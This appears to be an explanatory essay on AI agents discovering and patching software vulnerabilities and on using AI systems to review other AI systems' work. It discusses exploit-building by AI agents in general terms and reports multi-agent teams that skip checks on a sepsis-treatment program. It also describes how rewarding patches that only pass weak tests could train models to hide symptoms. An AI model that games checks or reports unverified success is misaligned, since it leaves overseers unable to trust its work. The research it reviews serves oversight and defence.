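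A third advantage is that attackers often need more than one flaw. Firefox runs each website in a restricted process, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to escape from it. Anthropic acknowledged that such layers of defense would have stopped some exploits that Claude wrote for Firefox. When GLM 5.3 attacked the latest versions, it needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past these layers, and Mozilla has since fixed that flaw. Layers also make patch checking less critical, because an incomplete patch does less harm if another barrier holds.

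Changing the program's design can go further and block a whole class of attacks. After several reports of one type of escape, Mozilla changed Firefox's architecture instead of fixing each case, and found that the models could not get around the new protection. However, CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises Lohn's argument that layers of defence may fail against attackers who adapt and work on a large scale.

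Others doubt that AI helps attackers where they most need it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI makes cyber operations more efficient but not more effective, so defenders probably have more to gain from automation.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed:

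expected usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

If N is 100 and each side finds 10 flaws, the attacker can expect to find 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by searching for flaws, because attackers rarely find the same ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this holds when both sides find few flaws, but not when they find most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools than when people do the searching, which would favour defenders.

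The model assumes that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it, which is true only if they also fix it properly. If defenders properly fix only a share v of the flaws they find, the formula becomes A × (N − vD) / N. The table shows the results for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix 80% | Usable if they fix 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
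| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

At 80 per cent, more searching by both sides still helps defenders in the end, but later and by less. Below 50 per cent, it always helps attackers. This extension assumes that attackers can still use every flaw defenders fail to fix, which is pessimistic because even a poor patch usually blocks the known attack.

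Two 2026 models also treat repair as the constraint. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) show that speeding up attack and defence by the same factor can still make defenders worse off, because the bottleneck can move to another stage of the defence. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) adds that triage gets worse when the queue is overloaded. In its model, faster discovery alone therefore isn't enough for resilience, which depends on how quickly defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws.

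### Whether a program runs out of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which defenders gain, depends on the supply of flaws being finite. Mozilla is confident that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find every one. The title of Dontje's (2026) article for Cisco's security group Talos, *There's only so much code*, suggests the same hope. Microsoft's monthly security advisories averaged 100 before June, then reached 975 in September and 1,415 in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time.

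Lohn and Jackson are more doubtful. They describe the number of new flaws found each week as C × t^(−α), where t is the number of weeks spent searching, C is the starting rate and α measures how quickly that rate falls. Simple fuzzers have an α of 2 to 4 and find almost nothing new after a few months. Bug bounty participants had a collective α of about 0.4. At that value, a group that starts by finding six flaws a week still finds about one a week after a year and one every two weeks after ten years.

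If agents search like those people, only faster, defenders won't find all the flaws soon. Lohn and Jackson warn that more creative search tools could backfire by steadily turning up flaws that defenders have to manage and attackers can exploit. For defenders, they prefer tools that find many flaws quickly before release.

In November, about six months after Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. The supply of undiscovered flaws had not run out, but the figure doesn't show whether it is shrinking. Some of the 81 may have been in new code, and GPT-6 Cyber was stronger than the model Mozilla had used in April.

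New code weakens the defenders' case even if old code has a fixed number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders find flaws faster than developers introduce them. Mozilla itself warns in a footnote that AI-written code could grow too complex for people to understand, making bugs harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve.

### Bad patches or slow updates

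If slow updates cause most of the harm, better patch checking will achieve little. In a rough comparison using Lohn and Jackson's model, slow updates leave more systems open to attack at first, but bad patches do later. If one patch in five leaves the flaw exploitable and nobody notices, the bad patches raise the share of systems open to attack on day 55 only from 41 to 43 per cent, because most systems have not installed the patch anyway. After a year, they raise it from 8.5 to about 23 per cent.

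As updates get faster, bad patches account for more of the remaining risk. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, so their users may soon be at greater risk from incomplete fixes than from late ones. Late fixes are the greater risk for a medical device that its owner can rarely take offline.

The attack data support both concerns. The exploits that agents built from unreleased fixes, and Nisimi's missing fixes, reflect failures to deliver fixes. Project Zero found that a quarter of the zero-day exploits of 2020 were slight variations on known flaws, which suggests poor patches. That figure predates agents, and people wrote those patches.

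### Whether attackers need reliable agents

The attackers' advantage also depends on how much their own agents' mistakes hurt them. In 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview triggered seven flaws every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 triggered only one every time. An attacker can usually work with the less consistent model, because failed attempts on a private copy of the program waste only computing time.

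False findings probably burden defenders more than attackers. Maintainers have to review reports by hand and can't safely ignore them, while an attacker can discard any finding that doesn't quickly lead to an exploit, even if the flaw is real. False findings still waste attackers' money, as the $100,000 spent on Chrome suggests.

Reliability matters more once an attack reaches the target, because a failure can then alert the defender. Lohn and Jackson illustrate this with phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into letting them in. With typical click and detection rates, an attacker who sends 26 messages to an organisation has a 28 per cent chance of getting in unnoticed. With 100 messages, the chance is only about 8 per cent by their formula, because someone will probably report one. Criminals who attack thousands of organisations can accept such failures more easily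 than a spy with a single target.

### Whether checking improves faster than finding

On the published benchmarks, AI agents have improved faster at finding flaws than at fixing them correctly. GPT-5.4's success rate at finding flaws in CyberGym-E2E was nearly three times that of Claude Opus 4.5. On PatchBench, newer models raised the share of crash-stopping patches that passed the other checks by at most 15 percentage points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

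AI agents have also improved quickly at skills that attackers use. Opus 4.5 could trigger only 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws using their published fixes, while Opus 4.8 could trigger 11 and Mythos Preview 14.

Many projects, though, are still limited more by how few flaws they can patch than by the quality of the patches. By November, maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws reported through Anthropic's open-source programme. In the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching starts to help defenders when 50 per cent are patched. The share patched will rise as maintainers work through the reports, but overloaded volunteers may stay below 50 per cent for a long time, while a company with Mozilla's resources can fix most of what it finds.

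The same agents could therefore help defenders of one program and attackers of another. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that policymakers look for especially vulnerable targets rather than try to work out which side AI favours overall. On current evidence, those targets include projects with too few maintainers and devices that owners can't update quickly.

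## What it means for using AI to check AI

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. People struggle to keep up with its output. Review time per pull request rose by 91 per cent in teams that used AI heavily, according to figures cited in Shen and colleagues' study of AI reviewers for Django.

Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on AI systems to review each other's work. OpenAI's 2022 plan, for example, was to have people evaluate models with AI assistance and later to automate much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. That research would influence how companies build the next models, so a flaw that reviewers missed could affect those models too. Models that judge patches often accept wrong ones, which is a poor sign for such plans. But supporters have some reason for optimism, because judging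 work is usually easier than producing it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, made this case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Leike also cites NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where separate committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject papers, even though a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and only about 12 to review. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 63 per cent of the time, and even careful committees can miss the same mistake.

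Leike (2023) used software bugs as the main example in a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every subtle bug in a large codebase. But if an AI assistant names an input and the line of code that mishandles it, a person can check that claim fairly easily without trusting the assistant. Leike acknowledged that the assistant might not find all the bugs.

The 2022 essay also lists exceptions. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge. If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

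In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that whether checking is easier than doing depends on the task. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and Wei says the same is true of some data-processing programs. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. People can also make a task easier to check through preparation, such as writing tests that cover most cases.

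John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is much less optimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he claims that researching almost any household object closely would reveal flaws that would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects alignment research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, although he thinks there is some chance that delegating most of it will succeed.

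Readers' comments on the essay take both sides. One points out that a buyer gains from a flawed product if it is still better than anything the buyer could have made with the same effort. Another describes a customer who hires a contractor to write part of an app in C. The customer could in principle check the code with formal verification, but describing exactly what the code should do would take at least as much work as writing the code.

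Leike and Wentworth could both be right, because Leike compares judging with producing, while Wentworth asks whether people can judge well enough to rely on the result. Judging a patch could be easier than writing one and still be too hard to do reliably.

### Which side software fixes support

*Confirming a finding* supports Leike's view when the finding comes with a working PoC. Curl's most serious flaw of the year came with one, and the team confirmed it within hours. Findings without a PoC are more like the essay in Wei's example, because reviewing them can take far more effort than producing them.

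*Showing that a flaw can be exploited* most clearly supports Leike's view. In ExploitGym, a program can check almost immediately whether an attack has retrieved the secret value, but producing such an attack is much harder.

*Validating a patch* mostly supports Wentworth, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the photo program's export function won't think to check it. On the AI Cyber Challenge flaws, checking Claude Code's patches also cost far more than generating them. But many of those patches were wrong, and producing reliably correct ones would have cost more. If Mierczuk and colleagues are right that judging a complex fix often takes the same understanding as writing one, such fixes are like Wei's 900-digit sum, which takes about as much work to check as to do.

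Leike still has a point about patches. In Team Atlanta's experiment, an agent that chose among several patches usually did better than any of the agents that wrote them. And if a reviewer finds an input that breaks a patch, anyone can confirm the failure by running that input.

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that tasks can be hard to verify in several different ways, two of which matter here. Ruling out a remaining memory error is laborious because a tester has to try many inputs, though a sanitizer can check each one. Whether a bug in curl counts as a vulnerability depends on what the project promises its users, so running more inputs doesn't settle it. A reader commenting on the essay expects AI to take over tasks that are merely laborious to check much sooner than other kinds.

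### A proof that anyone could check

Mathematics shows how much a precise statement helps. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody could read that much in a day, but Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

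- *The statement is right.* Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully vetted.
- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the one in Mathlib.
- *The proof is valid.* Several independent proof checkers accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

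*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through the full proof in 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code to run the checks, so the same company's AI helped with both the proof and its verification. But the verdicts came from the proof checkers, so nobody had to rely on Claude's opinion of the proof. A maintainer who accepts an agent's summary that "all tests passed" is relying on the agent's own account of the results.

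The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers, just as the claim that a patch is correct covers every input. Such a claim can therefore be easy to check once somebody has stated it exactly and proved it. Experts had agreed on the formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, but a patch rarely comes with an exact statement of what the program should do.

Some software does, such as Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Cedar's developers build a working model of it in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then compare the model's behaviour with that of the production code. The proof covers only the model, however, and only testing connects the model to the software that customers use. An access rule is also easier to specify than everything a photo program should do.

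### AI critics and code reviewers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model based on GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and record them, so that the researchers would know what the critic should find. Leike, a co-author, had recommended this method in the 2023 talk as a way to measure progress on work that people can't reliably judge unaided.

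CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who rechecked the answer agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Reviewers without the critic's help gave such low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The critic's reports were therefore useful for deciding what to recheck, although about three-quarters of them didn't reveal a serious problem. The code in these tests was short and never spanned several files.

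Newer benchmarks use changes to whole projects, and their results differ widely. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight models detected more than 31 per cent of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. All eight did worse when given more context. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) object to using reviewers' comments as the standard in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, because some comments are trivial and reviewers also miss problems. They counted only bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer then examined that pull request without being told it contained a bug.

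The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9 per cent of 1,000 open-source cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7 per cent. Opus 5 caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people noticed before merging and 64.2 per cent of those they found only later. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had already got past the project's own review.

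These scores don't measure false alarms. A reviewer could make five unfounded comments on every good pull request without lowering its score. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

The reviewers did much worse on one company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. This fits Wentworth's objection, since a reviewer can't tell where to look without information about what the project depends on. The agents relied mostly on reading, and Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10 per cent of its turns. Agents also sometimes accepted a misleading description of the change. Prompts that encouraged them to explore more raised scores by up to 5.8 per cent and cost 10 per cent more. Using several agents raised scores by 4.7 per cent but cost more than five times as much.

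AI reviews don't always help people as much as CriticGPT's did. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

In the Django study, Shen and colleagues found that when the Claude 5.5 models correctly rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the stricter test had exposed. A developer can check such a rejection, as Leike suggested. An approval gives the developer much less to check and is often wrong. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful for sending patches back than for deciding which ones to merge without human review.

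### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that adding more agents can lead to less checking. Either one agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour. In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

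With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. But better models didn't always have larger gaps. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

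A lack of checking seems to explain most of the gap on the sepsis task. The teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data and to notice that it missed patients. With Mythos Preview, they were also less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for these differences statistically. The link between checking and the gap was weaker on the news task.

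Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the photo program, one agent might approve the display function and another the export function, while nobody tests the finished program by opening a faulty photo. A safety lead would be responsible for that test.

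Dividing the work isn't always harmful. It helped in AnyPoC, where one agent is clearly responsible for the final check, which is to rerun the PoC. The sepsis results partly reflect a choice between safety and cost rather than a failure to notice mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

### Whether a bad behaviour is really gone

Developers face a similar problem when they train a model to stop behaving badly. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in response to certain prompts, then answers the same prompts safely after more training. Like rerunning a PoC after a patch, this shows that the known cases no longer fail, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to prompts nobody has tried.

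The team experiments show that a test in one setting may reveal little about behaviour in another. Anthropic had trained all these models to behave well, but they often made less safe choices in a team than alone. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that tests of a single agent can't predict how a team using the same model will behave, and that a small gap between the two on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on others. They didn't test whether training had removed a particular behaviour, so their results are only indirect evidence on that question.

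In the 2022 essay, Leike writes that developers always bear the burden of showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. He suggests measuring, among other things, how much time and effort people need to make a model fail. This is similar to fuzzing a patched program and has the same limits. But a patch reviewer can also trace the routes through the code, and nobody can yet do the same with the billions of learned numbers that a model's behaviour depends on.

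Weak checks can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for outputs that pass a check. If the check only reruns the PoC, a patch that adds the length check to the display function earns the same reward as one that adds it to the reader, so training could teach the model to fix symptoms. If developers had trained Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on PatchBench's hard tasks using only the PoC as a check, about 39 per cent of the rewarded patches would have failed the benchmark's stricter checks.

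McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that training on human feedback could produce dangerous behaviour if it strongly exploits consistent flaws in people's judgement. The evidence on patches is mildly reassuring so far, because newer models' patches pass those stricter checks more often. That would be surprising if training had mainly taught the models to hide symptoms, although progress might have been faster with stricter checks.

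Wei argues that AI learns a task more easily when the check is fast and closely matches the quality of the solution. A sanitizer comes close to providing such a check for PoCs, whereas rerunning one PoC checks a patch quickly but unreliably. This may partly explain why agents have improved faster at finding flaws than at fixing them correctly. Developers can check patches more reliably when they train agents on old flaws, because they can compare each patched program's output with that of a known correct fix.
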